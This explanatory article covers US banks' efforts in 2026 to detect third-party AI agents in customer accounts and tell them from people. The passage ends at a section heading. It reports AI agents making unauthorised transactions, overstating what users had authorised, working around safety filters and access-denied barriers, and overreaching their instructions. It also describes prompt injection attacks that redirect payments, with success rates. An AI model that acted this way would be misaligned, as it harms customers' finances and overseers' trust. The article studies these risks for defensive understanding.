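# How banks detect AI agents in customer accounts and tell them from people

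## What US banks found in customer accounts in October 2026

In October 2026, large US banks were finding AI agents at work in their customers' accounts. Customers had let most of these agents in with their own passwords. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 22 October, reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Those people also said that some agents were attempting things their users did not appear to have asked for, and that banks had difficulty telling unauthorised agents from humans. Several banks had by then restricted outside agents and begun to rewrite their terms of service.

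The reliability of these reports depends on their source. Executives have spoken on the record mainly about what their firms block. Descriptions of what agents did once inside customer accounts come from people who declined to be named.

### AI agents and the launch of Muse

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as logging in to a website and paying a bill. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, used email to explain how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot helps draft the text, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply.

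The user gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. It reads the web page, clicks or types something, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or needs the user. A standing order also pays bills unattended, but a programmer fixed its steps beforehand. Because an agent picks its steps as it goes, the same request can lead to different clicks on different days.

A third-party agent comes from a company other than the bank that holds the account. The best known in this affair is Muse, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate on a person's behalf and keep working after the person closes the app. Most of what people need from it is free, and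 Meta promised that using it would require no technical experience.

Agents of this kind existed before Muse. In June 2026, three months before Meta offered an agent to anyone with a phone, Ward, one of the experts in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, said he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would flag the activity as anything but him. This is a guess about one bank, though from someone in the industry.

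### How an agent gets into an account

Banks commonly ask for a username and password at login, then for a one-time code, a short number sent to the customer's phone or email. An agent can get past the password through credential sharing, in which a customer gives their username and password to another person, company or program. When the bank's page asks for the code, the agent can message the customer, who reads the number off the phone and passes it on. If the customer has connected the inbox that receives the code, the agent may be able to fetch it without help. In both cases the bank receives a correct password and a correct code, which is good evidence that whoever or whatever logged in had access to the customer's secrets but poor evidence of who or what typed them.

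Meta says that any credentials a person shares with Muse, including passwords typed directly into the agent's browser, go into secure storage, and that Muse can use them without the AI model seeing them. This helps prevent the model from repeating a password where it should not. It makes no difference to the bank, because its login page receives the same password either way.

A successful login opens a session, which includes everything done until logout. Typically, the bank's server gives the browser a long random string, called a session cookie, and the browser sends it back with every click. The server matches the string and treats the click as the customer's. An agent that logs in with the customer's password to look up a balance therefore has the same options as the customer, including making transfers, adding payees and changing the address. The bank may require another code before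 a risky step. Otherwise, the only limits on the agent are those set by its developer and user.

Agents also differ in where they run. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where each person gets a virtual machine (a software-made computer on shared hardware) with its own browser. Meta calls this a Muse Secure VM. When Muse opens a bank's website, the connection comes from Meta, through a browser the bank may never have seen. Other agents run on the customer's own laptop or phone and control the browser already there, so the bank sees a familiar device on a familiar home connection. The customer may also have logged in before handing over to the agent, which then continues the session without the customer having shared a password. Mills did not report which kind of agent the banks had found.

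### Budgeting apps and data aggregators

Software has been reading customers' bank accounts for years, and most banks now accept it. The usual intermediary is a data aggregator, a company that collects a customer's account data from banks and passes it to budgeting and other apps. Older services used screen scraping, in which the customer handed over a password and a program logged in and copied the figures off the page. eMarketer's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* describes how banks then opened programming interfaces, which are channels made for software, and signed agreements with aggregators, so that in many cases customers no longer needed to share a password.

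Under such an agreement, the customer approves the connection with the bank, and the bank issues an access token, a revocable digital key that lets a program do specified things without holding the customer's password. Often the token gives read-only access, so the program can see account information but can't move money or change settings. Mills gives the budgeting program Quicken as an example of an app that already has this access. The bank enforces the token's limits, so its server would reject a payment from a budgeting app with read-only access. If an agent tried to send the same payment from an ordinary session, the server would accept it unless another check blocked it, because the agent would be using the customer's own login.

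A single agent can reach an account through a data-sharing service or by logging in as the customer. In *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About*, a blog post that urges people to give up Muse, hrbrmstr (2026) notes that users can connect the agent to a bank account through Plaid, a large data aggregator. Muse also has a browser and a store of passwords. The agent's name alone therefore does not show whether a customer has given it limited access or access to the whole account. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts, but that customers may still grant limited, read-only access to certain open banking providers, which are firms that receive account data with the customer's consent.

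Before AI agents arrived, financial firms already had a position on credential sharing, some practice in enforcing it, and critics who thought customers should decide who can see their accounts. In November 2025 the brokerage Charles Schwab asked clients to reset their login credentials to curb access by outside vendors, shortly after its rival Fidelity had taken similar action. Both firms said they were protecting client data. InvestmentNews' *Schwab joins Fidelity in credential-sharing crackdown; Pontera escalates Fidelity blame* (2025) reports a complaint by Pontera, whose service accesses customers' 401(k) retirement accounts, that Fidelity had locked thousands of consumers out of their own accounts.

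### What Axios reported

Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks racing to contain the risks of agents. Mills also wrote that some of these banks were aware of unauthorised access, but did not say which. The article therefore does not establish that any of the four named banks had found agents in its customers' accounts.

According to the Axios report, the "unauthorised" agents had usually entered accounts with the customer's permission and login. They lacked the bank's permission, since most banks' guidelines require humans to log in to their own accounts. The customer was usually breaking the bank's rules for convenience. A clearer name for such software is "unvetted agent", meaning a third-party agent that the bank has not reviewed or approved, whether or not the customer has allowed it in.

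The sources also said that some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres, and that some had tracked agents that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Only the second finding is alarming in itself. A call doesn't show that an agent has departed from its instructions, because the user may have asked it to call. Muse is advertised for this use, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes it as able to "call customer service on a user's behalf". A bank may still dislike such calls because its staff expect to be talking to the account holder.

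Mills gives no details of the independent actions. The article includes no example of a transfer, purchase or changed setting, and no customer complaint about one. Executives called the situation horrifying, but the fears they described to Axios were about what an agent might do if its user had authorized it to buy things or move money. One official said the industry had grave concerns about agents taking steps that could affect customers' finances.

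Mills also reports that many banks are broadly unable to tell whether a user is directing an agent's activity. One bank executive struggled to tell one agent from another, and to tell an agent that a user had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and gained access to a customer account. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about independent actions, because a bank that cannot tell whether a user directed an action needs some other reason to think the user did not. A customer may have called to say so, or the activity may only have looked odd to someone watching. The article does not give the reason, so the safer reading is that some banks have seen behaviour they could not explain.

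Current agents would often behave this way even when they work as intended. Meta writes that once a person shares a goal, such as lowering a bill, Muse helps to make a plan and then "advances the work on its own". Suppose a user asks an agent in September to lower their bills, and at three one morning in October it opens the bank's website to look through old payments. The user gave no instruction that day. Whether the visit went beyond the request depends on what the user meant in September, and the bank has no record of that conversation.

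Several industry and bank executives said that customers would want to use agents and that banks would have to find a middle ground, but for now they thought it too risky to be permissive. Some banks were planning how to secure or restore customers' access quickly on the "day after" a serious incident, just as banks plan for many things that have not happened.

### Morgan Stanley's statement

A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, told Axios that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. The statement neither confirmed nor denied that the bank had found AI agents in customer accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the company had not observed instances of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". In the same article, sources familiar with the decision said that Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents.

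The two can both be true, because a bank can block agents before any have got in. The statement is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only "rogue" agents, and people in finance were using that word in at least two senses that month. The executive who spoke to Axios meant an agent that had got into an account without a user's authority. A few days later Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, used "rogue agents" for software that logs in on the client's behalf, which includes agents the client has invited. If Morgan Stanley meant the first sense, its statement doesn't rule out agents that customers had authorized. If it meant the second, the bank was denying that the Axios finding applied to its own platforms.

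Morgan Stanley reported seeing no agents, but a bank can only see the agents it is able to recognise, and Morgan Stanley did not describe its detection methods. Still, the company made the statement in its own name, and the anonymous sources did not say that Morgan Stanley in particular had found any agents. These accounts do not justify listing it among the banks that discovered agents in their customers' accounts.

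### Schwab's count of blocked logins

Schwab, which owns a bank as well as its brokerage, has given figures publicly. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the CEO, Wurster, from an earnings call on 15 October and a keynote speech to financial advisers on 28 October. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026), written for the technology site Gizmodo, reports what he told Bloomberg TV on 16 October. A fourth version, in PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), links the number to Muse.

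| Date in October 2026 | Occasion | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Earnings call, quoted by Cohen | Blocks on outside agents, from a daily report | "it's not many" |
| 16 | Bloomberg TV, relayed by McKay | Weekly blocks on "the big agents" | "in the tens and twenties" |
| 19 | News report by PYMNTS | Weekly blocks on Muse | dozens |
| 28 | Keynote, quoted by Cohen | Weekly login attempts by "a particular AI agent" | "30, 40, 50 times" |

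The figures in the column don't establish a doubling in twelve days, because they may not count the same thing. On 16 October Wurster was speaking of the big agents, perhaps individually or perhaps all together, and on 28 October of a single agent that he did not name. He was speaking off the cuff both times. The figures are of the same order of magnitude, and McKay reports that the weekly total had not yet reached the hundreds.

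It is also uncertain which agents Schwab had counted. In the Bloomberg interview, Wurster named Muse and said Schwab did not want clients to give it their passwords, because neither the firm nor the client could control what it did and nobody knew who would be liable. Cohen's article also names Instinct and OpenAI's Dots, but only in the reporter's own words. In his quoted remarks, Wurster connects only Muse with the blocking.

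Schwab counts login attempts. A client whose agent fails and tries again five times adds five or six to the count, so there are probably fewer clients than attempts. The count also leaves out every agent that Schwab's technology mistook for a person, and Schwab can't know how many it missed. An agent running on the client's own laptop is likely to be missed this way. The published number is therefore a minimum for attempts, and it gives little indication of how many got through.

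Wurster took this as a good sign, telling the advisers that clients did not seem to have much interest in giving these agents their credentials. That may well be right for a brokerage, where people keep their retirement savings. PYMNTS reports that 37% of the people its research arm classes as AI power users already treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking, which suggests wider demand. But that figure counts people who ask a chatbot about a budget as well as those who hand over a password, and power users are by definition unusual.

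Schwab's figures support one part of the Axios report well. Agents were trying to log in at a large financial firm with clients' credentials, and its chief executive, Wurster, said so publicly more than once. The figures have no bearing on the other part of the report, because Schwab stopped these agents at the login page. Wurster did not describe any agent operating inside an account.

### What later coverage added

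Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, published on 23 October, said that some agents were attempting to make transactions, and credited Axios. But Mills's Axios article had said that agents were attempting actions that appeared to be independent of instructions, and had mentioned purchases and transfers only as things that executives feared.

On 26 October, Kommersant FM, the radio station of the Russian business newspaper *Kommersant*, carried a column by Yana Lubnina titled *«Банкам пока сложно отличить человека от бота»* (roughly, "Banks still find it hard to tell a person from a bot"; Lubnina, 2026). Lubnina credits Axios for reporting that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Citi had noticed the problem, that agents were logging in with customers' own usernames and passwords, and that the banks were closing off access. She then writes that anonymous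 sources have told journalists about machines acting independently of their owners' instructions, such as by phoning call centres and sending letters to managers.

Axios did not mention letters to managers, and Lubnina gives no source for them. Mills also treated the call centres separately from the independent actions, but Lubnina's column presents the calls as an example of them. Lubnina does not claim to have interviewed a bank or any other source, and a radio column commenting on the news is not obliged to. But her column draws on the Axios report, so the two accounts together provide about as much evidence as one.

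Lubnina fairly observes that the banks themselves have so far said little about data leaks or large payments made by agents. On the same day, Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, a newsletter on financial technology, noted that the most alarming of the Axios claims had not yet been verified and that the blocking had begun about a week before the Axios article. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had announced on 13 October that his bank would not admit outside agents, and Schwab had followed on the 15th. This order of events fits the explanation from Mills's sources, that worry about agents in accounts had led banks to restrict them, but it fits equally well if the banks had read about Muse in September and acted as a precaution.

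### Missing figures and interested parties

Mills does not name an agent or say how many accounts were involved or how long the banks had been watching, so it is unclear whether they were seeing a few dozen enthusiasts or a common habit. Mills also reports no sum of money moved and no confirmed loss, so the harm remains a forecast. Bank of America's public remarks also concern possible harm. Albu reports that the bank was working with agent providers to avoid cases in which consumers cannot trace funds that an agent has moved, but does not report that any such case had occurred.

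The people supplying the evidence have a stake in it. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more, and Lubnina mentions a warning from the consultancy McKinsey that such agents could push banks out of the relationship with their customers. Schwab's shares fell by more than 6% in a single session on fear of Muse, as Cohen recalls, and Schwab is rolling out its own AI assistant. An executive in that position has a commercial reason to find outside agents horrifying, but also a reason to keep quiet about any agent that did real damage, since the news would alarm customers. It is hard to tell from outside which motive is stronger. Meta also has an interest in presenting Muse as an agent that stays within its bounds.

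Complaints about agents have continued. On 21 November hrbrmstr accused Muse of spending money unasked and reading private messages it had been told to leave alone. Meta says Muse asks permission before purchases, so if the accusation is accurate, it sometimes fails to ask. That would still not be the kind of case the Axios sources hinted at. Muse can pay through Link, a payment wallet that issues one-time card numbers, and an unwanted purchase through Link need not involve an agent inside a bank account.

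To confirm a case of that kind, an investigator would need the bank's log of the session and a record of what the customer had asked for. The customer and the agent's developer hold the second record. Meta, for example, says that Muse shows each user a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. A bank that has only the log can describe an action down to the second without knowing whether the customer wanted it.

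## What a bank has to tell apart

Websites have long tried to establish whether a visitor is a human or a bot. For a bank account the distinction is too coarse. It puts a customer's obedient agent in the same group as a thief's program, and a thief at a keyboard in the same group as the customer. A bank that wants to treat these visitors differently has four things to find out:

1. Is a person or software operating the session?
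2. If it is software, whose is it?
3. Did the customer let it in?
4. Is this particular action what the customer wants?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and the answers can change during a session. A customer may log in by hand, let an agent search for an old payment, and then take back control to pay a bill. To learn whose software it is, the bank must identify both the company that made it and the person it is working for, because someone with a stolen password can run a well-known company's agent. A customer who lets an agent read a balance has not asked for a transfer, even though the session allows one.

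### Why a correct login is not enough

A correct password and one-time code show that whoever or whatever logged in had access to the customer's secrets, but the bank cannot use them to answer any of the four questions. Its server receives the same characters whether the customer typed them, a password manager filled them in or an agent entered them, and the characters do not include the name of the agent's developer. A match is not evidence that the customer gave permission, because a criminal may have found the password in a data leak and talked the customer into reading out the code. The bank also cannot tell from the login what the customer wants done, because it checks both secrets before anyone has chosen an action.

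A bank may ask for another code when someone adds a payee or sends a large sum, and the message with the code can state the amount. If the customer reads the message, the bank comes closer to asking them about the transfer itself. But an agent that can open the inbox where the code arrives may both request the transfer and confirm it.

Two industry leaders told a June 2026 conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer, American Banker reported. Login checks are designed to keep out people who lack the customer's credentials, but an agent the customer invited has those credentials.

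### One transfer in six cases

Suppose a customer has had a roof repaired, and $2,000 then goes from their account to a payee the bank has not seen before. The password and security code were correct.

When money goes from a customer's account to a roofer, the customer may have sent it personally, asked a daughter who knows the password to send it, or told an AI agent to pay the roofer's invoice. In all three cases the right person has the money and nobody will complain.

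The same agent could also have paid by mistake, if the customer asked it to "deal with the roofer's invoice" and meant that it should compare the invoice with the quote. In another case, the customer did ask for payment, but the agent read a message in which a thief had planted text to redirect the money, and it paid the thief. In the sixth case, a criminal's program, rather than the customer's agent, logged in with stolen credentials and sent 2,000 dollars to an account the criminal controls.

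| Who or what sends the money | Person or software? | Whose software? | Did the customer let it in? | Does the customer want this transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Person | None | Not applicable | Yes |
| The daughter, with the password | Person | None | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, obeying | Software | A developer's, working for the customer | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, misreading its instructions | Software | A developer's, working for the customer | Yes | No |
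| The agent, misled by planted text | Software | A developer's, working for the customer | Yes | No |
| The criminal's program | Software | The criminal's | No | No |

A question separates two cases if they have different answers in its column. Asking whether a person or software is using the account separates the customer and the daughter from everything else. Asking whose software it is, or whether the customer let it in, picks out the criminal's program. Only the last column separates the obedient agent from the same agent making a mistake. The signals a bank might use to recognise software would not help there, because all three of the agent's rows involve the same software with the same permission.

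The last column is also the one customers care about. Most would group the obedient agent with the daughter and be annoyed if their bank grouped it with the thief.

The misreading agent and the misled agent have identical rows, so even a bank with all four answers could not tell them apart. Someone would have to find out why the agent acted. The reason doesn't affect whether the payment should go through, but it matters afterwards. If planted text misled the agent, a thief has a receiving account and may be trying the same thing on other customers. The reason may also affect who bears the loss.

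If the daughter had paid her own roofer without asking, the bank would have seen a person with the right password making a transfer the customer didn't want. Banks therefore had trouble knowing what a customer wants before AI agents existed. Agents add to the difficulty because they may act many times a month, on instructions that nobody at the bank has read.

### The conversation the bank never sees

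The last of the four questions is the hardest because the bank never sees the conversation in which the customer instructs the agent. The clicks and form entries the bank receives can be the same whether the customer wrote "pay it" or "check it".

Having the conversation would help, but someone would still have to judge whether the transfer matched it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether an agent has overstepped. The judge goes through the transcript message by message and lists every action and every material assumption. For each, the judge considers what a reasonable user would have expected, whether the action can be undone, and whether and when the agent disclosed it. If the user approved a step partway through, the judge does not count it against the agent. A bank applying these rules to a transfer would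 need the conversation right up to the moment the agent submitted it, since an approval given a minute earlier could change the verdict.

The bank could ask the agent whether the customer had approved the payment. The answer would usually be honest, but there is some evidence against relying on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts these cases, together with some others in which permission checks were switched off, at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. An agent stuck at a bank's payment page would also be trying to finish its user's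 task.

Some unwanted actions by an agent would never show up as a disputed payment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day, distinguishes "action overreach", such as phoning an airport when nobody had asked for a call, from "data overreach", such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. To the bank, the second would look like someone checking an account, and the customer might never learn of it. Of the 18 actions in the script, 7 went beyond the day's stated goals, but the researchers chose that number, so it does not measure how often agents overreach.

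### How often agents exceed their instructions

The published test closest to the misread invoice is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave its own models tasks that used email, messaging, web browsing and sales applications. It deliberately made the tasks hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, though each could be completed safely. It then counted outcomes that the user had not authorised.

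GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 6.8%. OpenAI also ran the tests with the confirmation policy that users get by default, which is a set of written instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. With this policy, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%.

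These failure rates come from a company's test of its own products, on tasks chosen to cause failures. The rate for ordinary bill-paying is probably much lower. The comparisons between the figures are more useful than their size. The written policy removed about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions without any change of model, but a smaller share of Astra's. This suggests that some errors remain even when the model is clearly told to ask first, such as when it wrongly treats a payment as already approved.

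OpenAI also tested what happens as work accumulates for its always-on agents, called Dots, which run on Astra. A customer's agent would be in this position if it were left in charge of household bills. Each agent received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a last one, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Some runs included an action that exceeded the task, 8.6% with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated all of these actions as moderate rather than severe; one example was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The agents did better when told that their permissions had changed, passing all 17 such cases in a separate test where conditions changed during a task.

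Blocking an agent does not always stop it either. In tests of OpenAI's models, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs where it met a barrier such as an access-denied message, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the tests left out safeguards that users would have. Still, if a bank blocks agents at one page, some will probably try another.

Tests like these may understate the problem. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents left to work alone in a realistic workplace, includes cases where an agent moves money without a required approval. It argues that violation rates may come out too low when the tested agent does not persist at its task as a deployed one would. OpenAI's results only partly fit this. Astra was no more likely to work around a warning when given more simulated time, from four minutes up to a year, but Dots overstepped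 more when given more tasks.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) raises a different problem, which arises in testing agents that write software. If the prompt states the limits of the job, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, and the test no longer shows whether it can work out the limits for itself. Bank customers are unlikely to state such limits. The instruction "deal with the roofer's invoice", for example, leaves out nearly all of them.

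### Prompt injection

An AI agent can understand its user perfectly and still be misled. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a page or message, and the agent reads it and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat.

AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the language model as text, and the model has to infer from context which words are instructions. Ordinary banking software keeps instructions and data separate, so it doesn't act on a payment reference that reads "send 2,000 dollars". George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

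An agent that handles bills may read the planted text in an email and then open the bank's website, in which case the bank sees only the resulting transfer. The customer may not see the text either. Willison has written that it is unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection.

Tests of how often planted text works give widely different results, partly because they assume different attackers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browsing agents on the same 1,024 tasks. The original planted text succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

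Some of those attacks were meant only to corrupt the agent's answer. Others required the agent to change something in the application, as a bank transfer would, and these were harder to carry out. They succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5, but at least 59.45% against each of the other models.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reached an apparently opposite result. Saban wrote attack templates by hand and tried them on two models from earlier in the year, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 multi-step attacks worked, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.60%. Saban argues that the rates of 42% to 98% in earlier papers come mostly from retired models and from attack text that a program had optimised.

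The two studies' findings are closer than their headline numbers. Fixed text rarely works on good recent models, but text that someone keeps revising against a particular agent works much more often. The risk to a bank's customers therefore depends on whether thieves will make that effort. Consumer agents are easy to obtain, so a determined thief could practise on them, and money is a strong incentive. Saban also found that attacks on coding agents succeeded up to 100% of the time against the same models that had resisted every multi-step attack in the browser. Resistance in one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to resistance in another, such as reading invoices.

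Developers report lower figures for their newest models. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeds 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, and that none succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 acted as a browser agent. OpenAI also sent Dots 16,600 attack emails in simulations, some meant to divert payments, and none succeeded.

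That last result is impressive, but the attacks came from a version of GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models to resist such text, so the agents had, in effect, been trained against a similar attacker. OpenAI also asked human testers to behave like real adversaries, and they found weaknesses. Their successful attacks usually needed considerable preparation, plus either advanced techniques or very permissive user instructions. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy and says the change fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

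The safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model. In tests of its 2025 browser agents, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards. To judge a session's risk, a bank would therefore need to know the product and its version as well as the model. None of these tests included Muse, and the executive who spoke to Mills was struggling to tell one agent from another at all.

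## Detecting software during login and in the session

A bank receives evidence about a visitor before anyone types a password. When a browser requests the login page, the bank's server gets the visitor's network address and some technical details of the software. Once the page loads, a script in it can record how the visitor types, moves the pointer and scrolls.

Large US banks have disclosed very little about which of this evidence they use against AI agents. Schwab has published counts of blocked logins but has not described its method. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that five large banks justified their restrictions by citing the difficulty of telling authorised activity from rogue activity. That does not show how well they recognise software in general.

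Security suppliers say more, but they have products to sell. In a press release titled *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026), Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, promises to help banks spot AI agents "at the front door" by combining evidence from cybersecurity, identity and fraud. This is the company's description of its own product, not a measurement.

The measurements below come mainly from university researchers who recorded agents and people using websites in 2026 and compared the recordings. None of the websites belonged to a bank.

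### Network address

Every connection carries a network address, which the server needs in order to reply. Public registers list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, so a bank can usually tell a data centre from a home broadband line or a mobile network. An agent in a remote browser, such as Muse, typically connects from a data centre. Few people do their banking from one, so such an address is a useful early sign of an agent.

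However, some customers appear to bank from a data centre. A virtual private network (VPN) relays a person's traffic through its own servers, and many employers route their staff's traffic through a central system. Data aggregators also connect from data centres, with the bank's agreement.

An agent on the customer's own laptop uses the customer's internet connection, so the IP address doesn't help the bank tell the agent from the customer. This arrangement is common. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents, five of which ran on the user's computer: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Only ChatGPT Agent and Manus, which the study lists as a Meta product, ran in the cloud.

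### The browser's declared identity

A browser sends short lines of text called headers with each request. One of them, the User-Agent, names the browser and the operating system. Checking it takes almost no effort, but it isn't proof, because whoever writes the software can set it to any text.

Programmers often automate Chrome in "headless" mode, without a visible window, and its standard headers then identify it as headless. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs on a website they built for the study. They recorded 30 visits by each of six agents, one visit by each of 30 people, and 30 visits by each of three conventional crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy pages. The agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all sent headers identifying headless Chrome and omitted the header that gives the user's preferred language. AutoGen,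 an open-source agent, sent headers that contradicted one another in 93% of its requests. Skyvern's headers were the most similar to a person's.

These declarations may reflect the laboratory setup more than the products. Claude and Gemini were tested as computer-use models, which generally operate a browser that somebody else supplies, so the researchers may have chosen the headless browser. Many consumer agents reveal less because they use an ordinary browser built on the same open-source code as Chrome. Wang and colleagues note that this makes their User-Agent lines generic.

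A few developers let their agents identify themselves, and Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of such programs. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the protected site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in the directory and so had probably identified itself. The other six finished their tasks, although Cloudflare stopped some background requests from the servers of three of the developers.

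Cloudflare's free controls mainly serve publishers who want to keep crawlers off their pages. A large bank would normally pay for something stronger, so the result is a poor guide to what banks can detect. It does show that any system that relies on agents to declare themselves can miss those that don't. Cryptographic signatures would not solve this problem, because they only make a declaration hard to forge.

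### Fingerprints of the connection and the browser

A fingerprint relies on traits that software reveals incidentally. The earliest is available before any page loads, when the browser opens an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Different programs send different lists. If the headers identify the browser as Chrome but the list matches a programming library, the visitor is probably a bot.

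Checking the connection works well against simple programs. Kang and colleagues identified all three crawlers without error from the connection alone. The method works less well against AI agents because most of them operate a real browser. The six agents fell into two groups based on the order of their encryption methods, but the researchers attribute the split to the machines the agents ran on, since Chrome changes the order to suit the processor.

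The table gives the results for each kind of evidence. The classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, had to identify each visitor as a particular agent, a particular crawler or a person. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the people and rarely labels anything else as a person.

| Evidence | Accuracy across all visitors | F1 score for people |
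|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Encrypted connection | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page (without crawlers) | 100% | 1.00 |

The classifier seems to identify people very well from either the connection or the headers, although it often confuses one agent with another. But to protect their privacy, the 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the research team, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the traits most likely to reveal a visitor's machine or network, the score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on the connection and hardly changed on the headers. A bank should expect lower scores than these because its customers use many kinds of computer.

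A second fingerprint comes from the browser. A script on the page reads its screen size, time zone, installed fonts, number of processor cores and similar details. Wang and colleagues turned these details into 418 features. They ran each of the seven agents 1,000 times on three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. Using only the browser's traits, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over the agents and the students.

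Most of the errors involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude. These three agents had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac, because the fingerprint described the computer.

Agents running in the cloud stood out more. Manus nearly always reported a Linux machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, no installed fonts and a clock set to universal time. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a single font, whether it presented its machine as Linux or as a Mac. Hardly any customers own computers like these. But a developer can change the machine at any time, and a bank would then have to learn to recognize the new one. ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint changed during the experiment, probably because OpenAI was altering the product.

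Browsers can also expose a flag when a program controls them. The flag is strong evidence of automation, but its absence means little because such settings are easy to alter.

### Recognising a known device

A bank may skip the one-time code when it recognises the customer's device. To recognise the device, the website leaves a cookie that stays in the browser after logout, unlike the session cookie. A bank may also keep the browser's fingerprint in case the customer deletes the cookie.

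When an agent first logs in through a remote browser, it looks like a customer using a new computer. The bank has reason to ask for a verification code, but the new device doesn't prove that an agent is present, since people buy new computers. If the customer supplies the code and the remote browser keeps its cookies, the bank may treat that browser as familiar, so the check most likely to draw attention to the agent on its first visit makes its later visits look safer.

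An agent in the customer's own browser runs on a device the bank has seen before. The browser sends back the cookies from the customer's earlier visits, and its fingerprint usually matches too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most local agents reported the computer's own details and did not change them between runs. The exception was Skyvern, which reported a different screen size and time zone from those of the Mac it was running on. This could make a customer's usual computer look new to the bank.

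| Evidence | Agent in a remote browser | Agent in the customer's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Usually a data centre | The customer's home, office or mobile network |
| Browser fingerprint | The developer's cloud machine | Usually the customer's computer |
| Cookies | None from the customer's own browser | Those from the customer's earlier visits |
| Typing and pointer | The agent's | The agent's, perhaps mixed with the customer's |

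Device recognition was designed to help a bank notice a thief who has a customer's password but not the customer's laptop. When an agent runs on that laptop, the bank sees the customer's usual device, so it has to rely on what happens in the session to detect the agent.

### Typing, pointer movement and scrolling

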